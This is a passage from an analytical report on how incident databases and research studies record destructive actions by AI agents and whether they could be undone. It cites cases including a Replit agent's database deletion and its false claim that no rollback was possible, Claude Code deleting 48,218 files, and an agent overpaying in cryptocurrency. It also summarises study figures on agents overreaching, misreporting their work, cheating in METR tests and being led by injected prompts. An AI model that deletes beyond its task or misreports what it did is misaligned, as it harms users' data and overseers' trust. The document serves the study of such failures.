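| How much came back? | Apparently everything | None reported | Unknown | Most, some of it rebuilt |
| Who held the means? | AWS | The recipient | Yue, for 30 days | Unknown |
| Time and cost | About a day; 10 percent more for AWS | Not applicable | Unknown | Unknown |
| What remains lost? | A day of service, perhaps some submissions | About 52.4 million tokens | Unknown | Unknown part of the content |

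AWS held the snapshot all along, so the correct entry for the first field was already "yes" when Grigorev looked at his empty console. Even the company that holds the data can be wrong at first about whether it can be recovered. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups.

The "Did anyone use it?" field needs a value for failed attempts, so that the record distinguishes a failed restoration from a decision not to try. Without a restoration test, a backup is only a probable means of undoing an action. Grigorev admits that he had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups. Since the incident, an automated job has built a new database from the latest backup every night and run a simple query on it.

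The field for who had the means to undo the action matters for the same reason as in the Replit case. Any Gmail user can use Yue's recovery method, while Grigorev needed a support engineer. The recorded time needs a start and an end, as the PocketOS case showed, and the record should include any deadline.

The remaining loss can differ from the total minus what was restored. A full restoration can still leave losses, such as the day when students couldn't hand in homework, and a file that was never restored is no loss if its owner had been about to delete it.

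### A test on 48,000 files

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that has since been removed. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the agent had finished ten repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

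Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted files there. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

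Those 7,332 files need a separate entry because deleting them was part of the job. A record of "55,550 files deleted" would combine an authorized deletion with an unauthorized one.

For the other 48,218 files, the first field is harder to fill in. Git was the obvious way to restore them, but the script had also reached the folder where Git stores old versions of the code. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the file history unrecoverable.

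The value should be "unknown" rather than "no", with a note that Git's local history and a current remote copy were unavailable. An older copy may still exist, and none of the reports mentions whether the developer had a backup of the whole computer or tried to recover the deleted files from the disk. It is also unknown whether anyone restored anything, how much, and at what cost. Every value rests on one person's post, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale. For this case, the six fields therefore contain only one partial answer, and the developer would have to be asked for the rest.

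### What usually decides the value

Whether a deletion can be undone usually depends on whether a copy existed that the same command could not reach. Grigorev's visible snapshots were deleted with the database, PocketOS's backups were apparently deleted with the storage volume, and the Git history of the 48,000 files was deleted with the files. In the two cases that ended well, only the hosting company could reach the surviving copy. A report that "backups existed" is weak evidence unless it includes their location. How long a copy lasts also matters. Gmail, for example, keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days.

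Whether a payment can be undone depends on whether anyone other than the recipient can take the money back. A bank can sometimes stop a transfer, and a card company can reverse a charge. On a blockchain, usually nobody else can, so recovery depends on whether the recipient is willing to return the funds and how quickly they sell them. A coder should look for the payment method first, because reports often include it even when they don't mention recovery.

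Withdrawing a message or publication rarely undoes its effect. An agent can delete a post, and some mail programs can recall an email within a few seconds of sending, but someone may have read or copied the message by then. View counts, replies and screenshots are the best evidence of whether anyone did. If nobody saw the message, withdrawing it effectively restores the earlier state; otherwise, a coder can record at most that the text is no longer public.

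Code changes are often the easiest to undo, but Git can restore only what someone has saved in it. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes an agent that added 25 drafts to a file, all of which were erased by a Git command from the agent that had delegated the work. Restoring a saved version also doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. For instance, restoring an old Prisma file would not bring back the rows that Prisma had wiped.

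### "None" in the AgentRisk registry

AgentRisk (2026), a small public registry of agent incidents, had 18 entries on 17 March 2026. Each early entry gives reversibility a single value, which is "none" for the first, AR-001. That entry describes an agent that sent $250,000 in cryptocurrency instead of $4. This is probably the Lobstar Wilde case, judging by the amounts and the month. However, the entry doesn't name Lobstar Wilde or link to a report about it, and it dates the event to 14 February, six days before Pash is said to have given the agent its wallet.

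If it is the same case, even the size of the mistake is doubtful. AgentRisk says the agent overpaid by a factor of 62,500, which is $250,000 divided by $4. The $4 probably comes from the agent, which HodlFM quotes as writing afterwards that it had tried to send "four dollars". But the man had asked for 4 SOL. The agent reportedly meant to send 52,439 tokens, which would have been worth about $250 at the same price, so by that measure it sent about a thousand times too much.

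"None" is a defensible description of the payment method, because no sender can cancel a payment on that blockchain. But it adds nothing about the incident, since it would be equally true if the agent had sent the correct amount to the right person. A reader could also easily take "none" to mean that the recipient returned nothing, which the value doesn't record.

AgentRisk also enters "none" for Freysa, a 2024 online game in which players paid to try to talk an AI agent into releasing a prize. A player succeeded on the 482nd attempt and received $47,316. The transfer was as final as Lobstar Wilde's, but winning the money was the point of the game. As with the vases, the entry "none" does not reflect the amount involved, and here it also does not reflect whether anyone wanted the money back.

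"Partial" covers an even wider range. The Replit deletion is "partial", although the entry notes that the rollback worked and that the agent's claim to the contrary was false. A flaw that let outsiders take over any agent on a platform is also "partial", as is a demonstration in which researchers got an agent to copy private code into a public place. The code's owner can remove the public copy but can't make anyone forget it. Perhaps the coder chose "partial" for Replit because of the trouble the deletion caused, or because some recent changes may have been lost, but readers can't tell which from the value alone.

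### One value or six

There are good reasons to keep a single value. One field takes less time to complete, and a database with few volunteers may fill in one field on every record but six on hardly any. Coders will also agree more easily on one field than on six. If two coders agree 90 percent of the time on each of six fields, and their disagreements are unrelated, all six entries will match on only about 53 percent of records. News reports often contain only one sentence about recovery, or none, so many of the extra fields will be "unknown", as they are for the 48,000 files.

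But two coders can agree on a single value for different reasons. Both could enter "none" for Lobstar Wilde, one because the sender couldn't cancel the payment and the other because no tokens came back. Cohen's kappa would count this as agreement. On DataTalks.Club the same two coders would disagree, since the first would be thinking of the snapshots Grigorev couldn't see and the second of the database he got back. The disagreement would lower kappa and make the case look difficult, when the coders had answered different questions.

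Separate fields also make the unknowns less of a problem. For the OpenClaw emails, a single field forces the coder to choose between "reversible", which suggests that Yue got her emails back, and "unknown", which omits that she probably could have. With separate fields, the coder can enter what is known and mark the rest "unknown", and an editor can see what to ask her.

Separate fields also preserve detail that can't be recovered from a single value. A small database could start with two fields, recording whether there was a way to undo the action and how much was restored, and add others when the sources contain enough information. A fixed rule could still turn the second field into a single searchable label, such as "undone", "partly undone", "not undone" or "unknown". Under that rule, Replit would be "undone", with a note about the possible loss of recent changes, and Yue's emails would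 stay "unknown" until someone asked her.

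## From May 2026: how larger collections sort agents' actions

From May 2026, researchers were classifying agents' failures by the hundred, and in one study by the thousand. Asking an owner can fill a gap in a single record, but doing so for every case was impractical at this scale. Most of the new collections drew on material other than news reports, such as bug reports, chat logs or companies' own tests. They therefore include many mistakes too small for a newspaper to cover, but their labels differ too much to simply add up the counts.

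### Where the cases came from

Developers can report problems with a coding agent by filing a public "issue" on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, and three people then read the remaining 789 and confirmed 547. The researchers sorted these into 33 types of risk, which they identified from the issues and 185 academic papers. An issue can belong to several types. The most frequent were violations of a user's constraint or instruction (221 issues), destructive operations (134) and authorization bypass (100).

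Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied everyday work rather than filed issues, which people usually write only when something has annoyed them enough. They gathered 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents, from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their chat histories public. They used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The model proposed 29,896 episodes, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass because the quoted conversation didn't support the claim, which left 16,118. Two researchers checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

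The model then labeled each episode with one or more symptoms. In 38 percent of episodes the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated, in 27 percent it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23 percent it misreported its own work. "Self-initiated overreach", meaning action beyond the request, appears in 10 percent, and "operational execution error", such as a malformed command or a wrong path, in 3 percent.

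Two other groups went back to the public incident databases. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They screened 950 candidates and kept 695. Their 12 "failure modes" describe what went wrong between the system and the people around it. The most common are boundary violation (261 incidents), in which the system does more or reaches further than the user asked, and unclear provenance (224), in which people can't tell where information came from. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Amazon's Alexa. In 453 of the incidents a person took part in each step, so only the other 242 come close to the Replit and PocketOS cases.

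*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) codes 62 incidents, 35 from the AI Incident Database and nearly all the rest from accounts by companies and security researchers. It proposes a way for companies to govern agents, so it sorts incidents by the layer of control that should have stopped the failure. The four layers cover the single agent, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the engineering operations around a whole fleet of agents. The single-agent layer accounts for 52 incidents, or 84 percent.

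The smallest collection is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 entries in June 2026. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Eighteen entries come from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two or more companies shared the other two anonymously. Each entry has scores for overreach and deception, and 25 involve both. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, so the counts don't show how often agents behave this way.

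| Collection | Size | What the labels describe | Who assigned them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 GitHub issues | 33 types of risk | Three people | Kappa of 0.93 and 1.00 on two small test sets |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes | Symptom, cause, damage and resolution | GPT-5.4 | 78 percent between two people; model matched them on 82 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 12 failure modes | Two people | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the mode |
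| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 incidents | Four layers of control | A language model, with the first author settling disagreements | Kappa of 0.83 within one model, 0.64 between two |
| METR | 44 incidents | Degree of overreach and deception | METR, with Claude Opus 4.7 ranking entries within each tier | Not stated on the chart's page |

### How far the coders agreed

The highest kappas come from the GitHub issues, but they are based on only 69 issues. Two annotators first coded 100 issues together as training. They then coded sets of 30 and 39 on their own, and Al Hasan and Biswas compared the results with the first author's codes. A perfect kappa after that much joint practice shows that the annotators had learned to code as the first author did. Someone with only the written codebook might agree with the first author less often.

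Telukunta and colleagues had one language model judge 363 candidate reports twice, with differently worded instructions. The two runs agreed on 347 reports, for a kappa of 0.83, but this mainly measured how consistent the model was with itself. The researchers then gave the original instructions to a model from another company. Agreement fell only from 96 to 91 percent, but kappa fell to 0.64 because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most candidates don't qualify. Settling the disagreements between the two models added 13 incidents that the original model had left out, about a fifth of the final list.

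Tang and colleagues reasonably report percentage agreement instead of kappa, because their values are so unevenly distributed. But the low agreement on severity casts doubt on one of their main results, that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5 percent of episodes. That figure comes from GPT-5.4's labels. When two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, the model's severity value matched their agreed value in only 64.

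In each of the 36 mismatches, either the model or the researchers must have assigned a value other than "effort/trust cost only". If the model assigned another value about 10 times in the sample, as its overall rate suggests, the researchers did so at least 26 times. They would then have assigned "effort/trust cost only" to at most 74 percent of the sample. The other values include "none" and "unobservable" as well as real damage, so the model's labels may have made the episodes look either milder or more serious than they were.

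This scheme's severity field also records whether damage is easy or hard to reverse. The two researchers agreed on severity in 71 percent of episodes, less often than on any other field except the cause. Wang and colleagues also had relatively low agreement on "no effective repair", their label for harm that people could not undo, correct or get compensation for. Its kappa of 0.79 was the second lowest of the 12 modes.

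### Operations, faults and harms

A label that looks like an action can describe an operation, a fault or a harm. An operation is what the agent did through a tool, such as deleting, sending or paying. A fault is what was wrong with the operation, such as choosing the wrong target or taking a step nobody had requested. A harm is what followed, such as lost data.

| Collection | Operations | Faults | Harms |
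|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Destructive deletion, unauthorized modification (each combined with a judgement) | Constraint violation, API misuse | Data loss, financial loss |
| Tang and colleagues | None | Self-initiated overreach, operational execution error | Damage, by severity and location |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Boundary violation | No effective repair |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Only in short descriptions, such as "injected-prompt fund transfer" | A failed layer of control | None |
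| METR | None | Overreach, deception | None |

A researcher would have trouble finding every deletion with these labels, because Wang and colleagues use deletions as examples of five different failure modes. A folder of family photos that Claude Cowork removed is their example of limited visibility, and the Replit database is their example of insufficient control. The PocketOS database appears under "no timely intervention", Summer Yue's emails under "intervention or handoff failure", and a disk partition that Google's Antigravity agent emptied under "no effective repair". The modes are more useful to a designer deciding where users need a warning or a stop button.

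Al Hasan and Biswas come closest to naming operations, but they define destructive operations as "irreversible commands that permanently delete user data, code, or system files without authorization", which combines the action, its reversibility and its authorization in one label. Taken literally, the definition excludes the Replit deletion, because a rollback restored the data. A coder also can't apply it to an issue that never mentions a backup. The coders probably included such issues, so their count of 134 may be neither the number of deletions nor the number of irreversible ones.

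The same study records the agent's behaviour in a separate field. Among setup and configuration tasks, 65 issues have destructive operations as a type of risk, but the behaviour field has only 47 destructive deletions. Data loss appears in 170 issues overall, more than the 134 with destructive operations, presumably because an agent can also lose data by overwriting or corrupting a file. Anyone quoting a number of "deletions" from this collection would need to say which field it came from.

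Two collections use the word "overreach" differently. Tang and colleagues use it when an agent does something the developer didn't request and the developer objects. In a progress report, METR (2026) asks how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. An agent that changed a slide's layout without being asked could be overreaching for Tang and colleagues, but hardly for METR. An agent that escaped from a sandbox while nobody was watching could be overreaching for METR, but hardly for Tang and colleagues, because no developer was there to object.

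The labels in *The CASE Framework* describe the agent's action least directly. Telukunta and colleagues assign each incident to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it. A deletion, a leak and an unwanted payment therefore all count as single-agent failures if a narrower permission would have stopped them. This rule partly explains the single-agent layer's 84 percent share, as the researchers acknowledge. When secondary layers also count, human supervision plays a part in 69 percent of the incidents and engineering operations in 79 percent.

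### A question answered with a code change

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent, "Why does the login page load so slowly?" The agent finds a likely cause, edits two files and pushes the change to the shared copy of the code on GitHub. The developer writes, "I only asked why", and reverses the change with one command before anyone else has used the new version.

Real agents have made the same kind of mistake. In one session that Tang and colleagues quote, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the presentation's format. Wang and colleagues cite a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and Operator bought a dozen for about $31.

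| Scheme | Labels for the push | Severity and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Constraint and instruction violation, or authorization bypass | Severity 2 of 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Self-initiated overreach and misread developer intent | System damage, easily reversed; external state; developer took over |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation, at high autonomy | No label, since the developer could repair it |

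The GitHub scheme is the hardest to apply here. A constraint violation requires an explicit constraint or a direct instruction, and the developer only asked a question. Authorization bypass means getting around access controls, which the agent didn't do, because its login allowed the push. But Al Hasan and Biswas also include in this type commands that agents run without the user's verification, so a coder could choose it on that ground, and another careful coder could easily disagree.

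The push can't be a constraint violation under Tang and colleagues' codebook, which reserves that symptom for breaches of instructions the developer "stated literally". GPT-5.4 did not always apply the rule strictly. In one of the paper's examples of a constraint violation, an agent repeatedly changed the setup of a login service in ways that destroyed user accounts or risked destroying them. GPT-5.4's description of that episode mentions a constraint that "should have been inferred".

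One collection has 221 issues and the other has about 6,200 episodes with constraint violations, but adding the two counts would not give a meaningful total. The push might count as one of the issues, but it could not properly count as one of the episodes. The episodes also include cases where agents kept asking for confirmation after a developer told them to stop, which few people would report as a safety failure.

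The collections also differ in what they count as one case. One GitHub issue describes an agent that changed a configuration file against instructions, added code that crashed the live system, and falsely claimed to have undone the first change. Al Hasan and Biswas count this as one issue with several types of risk. Tang and colleagues told their model to separate episodes that involve different constraints or defects, so the same events could become three episodes.

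Some events may also appear in more than one collection. Wang et al. and Telukunta et al. both used the AI Incident Database, and a developer who shared a chat log could have filed an issue about the same session. To combine the collections, someone would have to return to the original material, remove duplicates, and recode each action under one set of rules. The combined record would then list the push as a push, with separate entries for the missing authorization and the successful reversal.

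### Mistakes too small for the news

The session logs contain 1,361 episodes with damage that was easy to reverse and only 11 with damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the 1,361, which include broken builds and failed tests, are too minor for a newspaper to report. The exact count of 11 is unreliable because the model agreed poorly with the researchers on severity. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with a second model, they reported only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2 percent of episodes. In the full collection, 2 percent would be about 320 episodes.

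The GitHub issues look far more severe. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of the 547 issues (27 percent) as critical, which their scale defines as immediate, irreversible harm. Much of the difference probably comes from selective reporting, since developers rarely write a public complaint about a mistake they fixed in a minute.

The scale's examples of critical harm also show that "irreversible" can mean several things. One example is the deletion of about 3,000 lines of working code, which a saved version might have restored. Another is $2,400 in wasted cloud costs. A developer had asked Claude Code to set up a service for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed after six months. The database could have been shut down on any day, so the action stayed reversible while the wasted spending grew. A record of this case needs the date when the developer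 noticed, because the loss depended mainly on that.

Session logs also show how developers and agents fix small mistakes. In 91.5 percent of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself without an objection in 3 percent. Developers took over more often in resolved overreach episodes (13 percent), probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to an agent which changes to remove. Agents were also more likely to correct execution errors themselves (about 20 percent of those resolved), because a malformed command usually produces an error message at once.

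Damage seems harder to reverse when it extends beyond the code the agent was working on, such as to the project's history or an outside service. This happened in 10 of the 11 episodes with hard-to-reverse damage, but in only about 24 percent of the easily reversed ones. This fits the larger cases of 2026, in which recovery depended on a copy that the agent's command had not reached.

Damaging episodes also affected systems outside the project more often when developers ran agents from a command line (7.8 percent) than when they ran them inside a code editor (1.6 percent). Wider access is a plausible reason, but Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

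### What each source leaves out

Chat logs are good evidence of authorization because they preserve the developer's exact words, but they are weaker evidence of actions. In about 4,900 of the episodes that GPT-5.4 rejected, an agent was said to have failed to do something that it might have done through a tool whose calls the chat didn't show. The activity logs that Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have shown whether the agent did it in many of these cases.

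Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects in the chat, so they would also miss a developer who silently reversed the login-page change. Of the episodes they did count, 91 percent have no visible resolution, so their figures on who repaired what describe a small and probably unusual share of them. The developers had also all chosen to make their sessions public, which a bank or a hospital would be unlikely to do.

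Users describe the damage in issue trackers, often with commands and error messages, but they frequently leave out the prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore coded observable signs of autonomy, such as whether the agent had write access and ran terminal commands. These signs provide part of the information a permission field needs, but they don't show which files or accounts the agent could write to. The collection also contains few failures from inside companies, and a large share of the issues concern a few popular tools such as Claude Code.

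METR can examine full transcripts of its own tests, which are better evidence than a complaint or a chat log. For the other incidents, it relies on what companies chose to disclose, often in little detail. None of the 44 incidents involves an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is mildly reassuring, but such an agent would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents.

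Public incident databases cover more kinds of systems and can include harm to people who never used the agent, such as a gym member who lost a place on a waiting list because someone else's agent was testing the booking system. But their coverage is uneven. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two databases, only six of 30 appeared in both. They also checked 280 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total.

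Researchers who code hundreds of database entries can also repeat old mistakes on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues describe Summer Yue's emails as "irreversibly deleted", although she could probably have restored them from the trash. The ROGUE-AI researchers worked on this kind of problem in October 2026 by checking reports against their sources.

Besides lacking a reversibility field, neither database records whether the agent had to stop for approval or how many actions it took after the last human input, as Wang and colleagues point out. Adding these fields would not ensure that they were filled in, as Kumar and colleagues found with the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026.

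## September 2026: why the permission and reversibility fields stayed blank

Wang and colleagues found that the two incident databases they searched lacked fields needed for agent cases. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, has fields for tool access, authority, reversibility and financial loss. But tool access is "unknown" on every record, and the sources contain too little information about the other three for analysis.

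The registry, published by the security firm Enkrypt AI, holds 487 events involving AI agents, all disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues selected them from 602 candidates. Enkrypt AI's *About AIR* (2026) compares the registry to CVE, the catalogue that gives each known software flaw a permanent number. In the registry, the Replit deletion is AIR-2025-0061.

### How an event gets into the registry

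A record needs at least one source that the curators retrieved and a sentence quoted from it word for word. The curators quarantine leads that fail this test and don't count them. Thirty records rely on secondary reporting, and Enkrypt AI says on its *Agent Incident Registry* page that it marks such evidence as medium confidence.

The rule keeps out events that someone half remembers or a language model made up, but it can't keep out false claims. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a quotation proves only that a source made the claim. An article quoting the Replit agent's false statement that rollback was impossible would have passed. The rule also requires only one quotation per record, so some fields may contain values that no quotation supports.

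The registry separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. Harm is realized only if a real party experienced the reported consequence. A researcher who breaks into a live system to show it can be done has only demonstrated a capability, unless the demonstration affects others. In one research project, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part, so its record counts as realized harm.

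Another field, causal role, records whether the agent acted itself, was the target of an attack, produced output that a person acted on, or was only made to give a certain response. This is useful for coding actions because it separates commands that an agent ran from commands that it suggested and a person ran. Kumar and colleagues mostly analyse the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. The table totals their counts by how each event became public.

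| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or misuse | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Researchers reported a flaw to the company | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| All | 336 | 81 (24%) |

The overall figure of 24 percent therefore depends mainly on how many findings security researchers published. If they had published twice as many findings, the share would have fallen without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues say that the figure describes the collection and does not estimate the risk of using agents.

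One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. This check could catch omissions and contradictions, but it couldn't measure agreement because the reviewer could see the existing labels, and people tend to accept a plausible value that is already there. The registry therefore has no Cohen's kappa. Kappa couldn't be calculated for tool access anyway. If two coders enter "unknown" on every record, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

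Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Anaconda (2026), a software company, announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, whose chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, is a co-author. A company that sells protection against attacks has an interest in which events count as attacks. Some of the registry's rules work against that interest, since keeping demonstrations separate makes the harm look smaller, and the paper emphasises failures that involved no attacker. But an independent process for correcting records was still only planned when the researchers froze the data on 5 September.

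### Three kinds of blank

For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how the controls performed. A control is any safeguard, such as a login with limited rights or a prompt for a person to approve a command. The curators rightly enter "unknown" for these records. That leaves at most 97 records for estimating how often approval prompts stop a deletion, and those are a poor sample because companies seldom report a control that worked.

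Tool access is unknown on all 487 records, and gaps in the sources can't fully explain this. Public accounts described what the Replit agent's database access and the PocketOS token allowed, so a coder could have entered something for both. Perhaps the field requires a full list of an agent's tools, which news reports never give, or perhaps nobody has filled it in yet.

Enkrypt AI's pages point to the second explanation. On its home page and in its description of the registry, Enkrypt AI promises a record of what the agent "could touch". But the list of what curators code, in its *Submit an incident* (2026), has no entry for tool access. The list does include "attack surface", but the 12 values for that entry are kinds of product, such as coding agent, browser agent and enterprise assistant. Replit's agent and the one that deleted PocketOS's database are both coding agents, although Replit's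 used access that the platform had given it and PocketOS's used a token it had found.

In some records with a blank reversibility field, there may have been nothing to undo, for example when researchers tested a flaw only on their own accounts. Of the 336 main records, 242 are reports of flaws or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved realized harm. For such records, the right value for reversibility would often be "not applicable". If a coder enters "unknown" instead, a reader can't tell whether an editor should look for the answer or there is none.

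The empty tool-access field also makes other labels harder to check. The registry assigns OWASP's code for tool misuse only if an agent stayed within its granted privileges. A curator who chose that code must have had a view of what those privileges were, but the field where readers would look for them is marked "unknown".

Kumar and colleagues want the registry to help people design better tests for agents, which would also require these fields. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in text returned by a tool. Every case needs an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of them with realized harm. They write that a test covering such failures would have to vary the workload, system state, permissions and means of recovery. Test designers can learn from the registry that agents delete things without an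 attacker's help, but not which permissions and backups to vary.

### Why the sources don't say

A reporter can write a complete story about a deleted database without saying what the agent's login allowed it to do or where the backups were kept. Reporters usually want to know what was lost, who was responsible and what the company says now. They may not know that an agent can have permission to do something nobody authorized, so they don't ask about permission and authorization separately.

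The people who collect the stories also have limited time. Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes an informal conversation with one prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database, who stopped looking for reports of an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. That is a sensible way to document a deletion, but it can miss a recovery that a later article mentions only in passing.

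Companies know more than reporters, but an accurate entry can embarrass them, for example by revealing that nobody had tested the backups. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework that would require participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. The guidelines were still a draft, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

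Even with curious reporters and open companies, a third problem would remain, because nobody may know on the day of a deletion whether the data can be restored. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that it can be hard to assess at the time of reporting whether harm can be remedied, and suggest making that field optional or leaving it for a follow-up report. They propose linking initial, follow-up and final reports with an identifier, and having the people filing them mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown.

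Under the European Union's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a company has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. Somebody therefore has to judge within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, which can be too early to tell. Neither Lemkin's app nor PocketOS was critical infrastructure, but recovering the data took about two days in each case. On the first day, a conscientious reporter could easily have called either loss irreversible.

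Companies have a reason to send a follow-up report when they have restored their data, but may prefer not to when they have given up. The body receiving the reports could deal with this by asking again after a fixed time and recording "no reply" separately from "unknown".

The registry could collect some of the missing facts by adding two questions to its submission form, with "I don't know" as an option, which would be worth the extra minute for senders. The form has fields for a source, an account of up to 2,000 characters, and contact details. Its instructions emphasize whether a real party suffered consequences, but it has no fields for what the agent had access to, whether a backup existed or what was recovered. Some senders will own the affected systems and may be the only people who can answer.

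The curators review the live registry weekly and correct records in place, so they could fill in the blank fields if the information became available later. Outsiders would need permission to fill the gaps in their own copies, because Enkrypt AI currently reserves all rights to the dataset. The company says an open licence will follow.

### What the blanks do to a percentage

The real reversibility field is too sparse to use, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that sources mentioned reversibility as often as they mention how controls fared, giving 97 known values among the 487 records, and that 40 of those 97 actions were irreversible. An analyst could divide 40 by 97 and report that 41 percent of the actions were irreversible.

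That figure is correct for the 97 records. For all 487, the share depends on the 390 blanks:

P(irreversible) = P(irreversible | known) × P(known) + P(irreversible | blank) × P(blank)

The vertical bar means "among". The data give every number except the share of irreversible actions among the blanks, which, without further assumptions, could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of the 390 actions with blanks was irreversible, the overall share is 40 out of 487, or 8 percent. If all of them were, it is 430 out of 487, or 88 percent.

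*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives this kind of bound for any outcome with missing values. The width of the range equals the share of missing data, which is 80 percent here, so collecting more records of the same quality doesn't narrow it. With 974 records, 194 known values and 80 irreversible actions, the range would still be 8 to 88 percent.

A conventional confidence interval would hide the problem. For 40 out of 97, a standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 32 to 51 percent. That range accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that the blank records differ from the others.

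To report 41 percent for the whole registry, the analyst must assume that the values are "missing at random", meaning that whether a source mentions reversibility is unrelated to whether the action was reversible. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal experiments, and it is doubtful for incident reports. A permanent loss is more newsworthy than a two-hour inconvenience, so irreversible actions may be overrepresented among the known values. But companies like to announce that they have restored everything, which would have the opposite effect.

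A weaker assumption, that the blank records are no more likely to be irreversible than the known ones, narrows the range from 8 to 88 percent to 8 to 41 percent. Readers who think that companies conceal their permanent losses will reject this assumption, but they can see that the narrower range depends on it. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

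A range of 8 to 88 percent is too wide for deciding how much to spend on backups, but it would stop someone from justifying that spending with the figure of 41 percent. It would also show an editor how much there is to gain from asking owners for the missing values. The objection that such ranges are too wide to be of any use is an old one. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar worst-case method for surveys in 1954, had come to agree with it by 1977.

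For example, suppose the registry's editors wrote to the owners in all 390 blank cases, and 195 replied, 39 of them to say that the action was irreversible. There would then be 79 known irreversible actions and 195 blanks, and the range would shrink to between 16 and 56 percent. The editors could also narrow the range without contacting owners, by sorting the blanks. If 240 of the original 390 turned out to be demonstrations with nothing to restore, the editors could mark them "not applicable" and leave them out. The range for the other 247 records would be 16 to 77 percent.

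Kumar and colleagues do something similar for disputed causal roles. They flag the records where it is debatable whether the agent really acted, and report how much the share of realized harm depends on them. Such bounds are much narrower if only a few labels are in dispute. For instance, if 20 of the 336 main records were doubtful, leaving them out would put the share between 19 and 26 percent, depending on how many of the 20 involved realized harm. The choice of systems to include can change the share more. The full registry also contains 44 records of machines that don't use generative AI, such as self-driving cars, and 43 of those involved realized harm. Adding all 44 to the 336 would raise the share from 24 to 33 percent.

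All of these ranges depend on the known values being correct. For example, the OECD entry for the Replit case lists "permanent data loss" and would count as a known irreversible action, although the data was recovered. The ranges also apply only to the events in the registry. Its curators searched in English, and one research site supplied the largest block of records, so even a complete reversibility field wouldn't show how often agents in general take irreversible actions.

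### What a company could write down

The missing facts are easiest to record while an agent is running, before anyone knows there will be an incident. In the same month, Pustozerova and colleagues published a list of what security reports about agents should contain, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Their list extends the one Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025.

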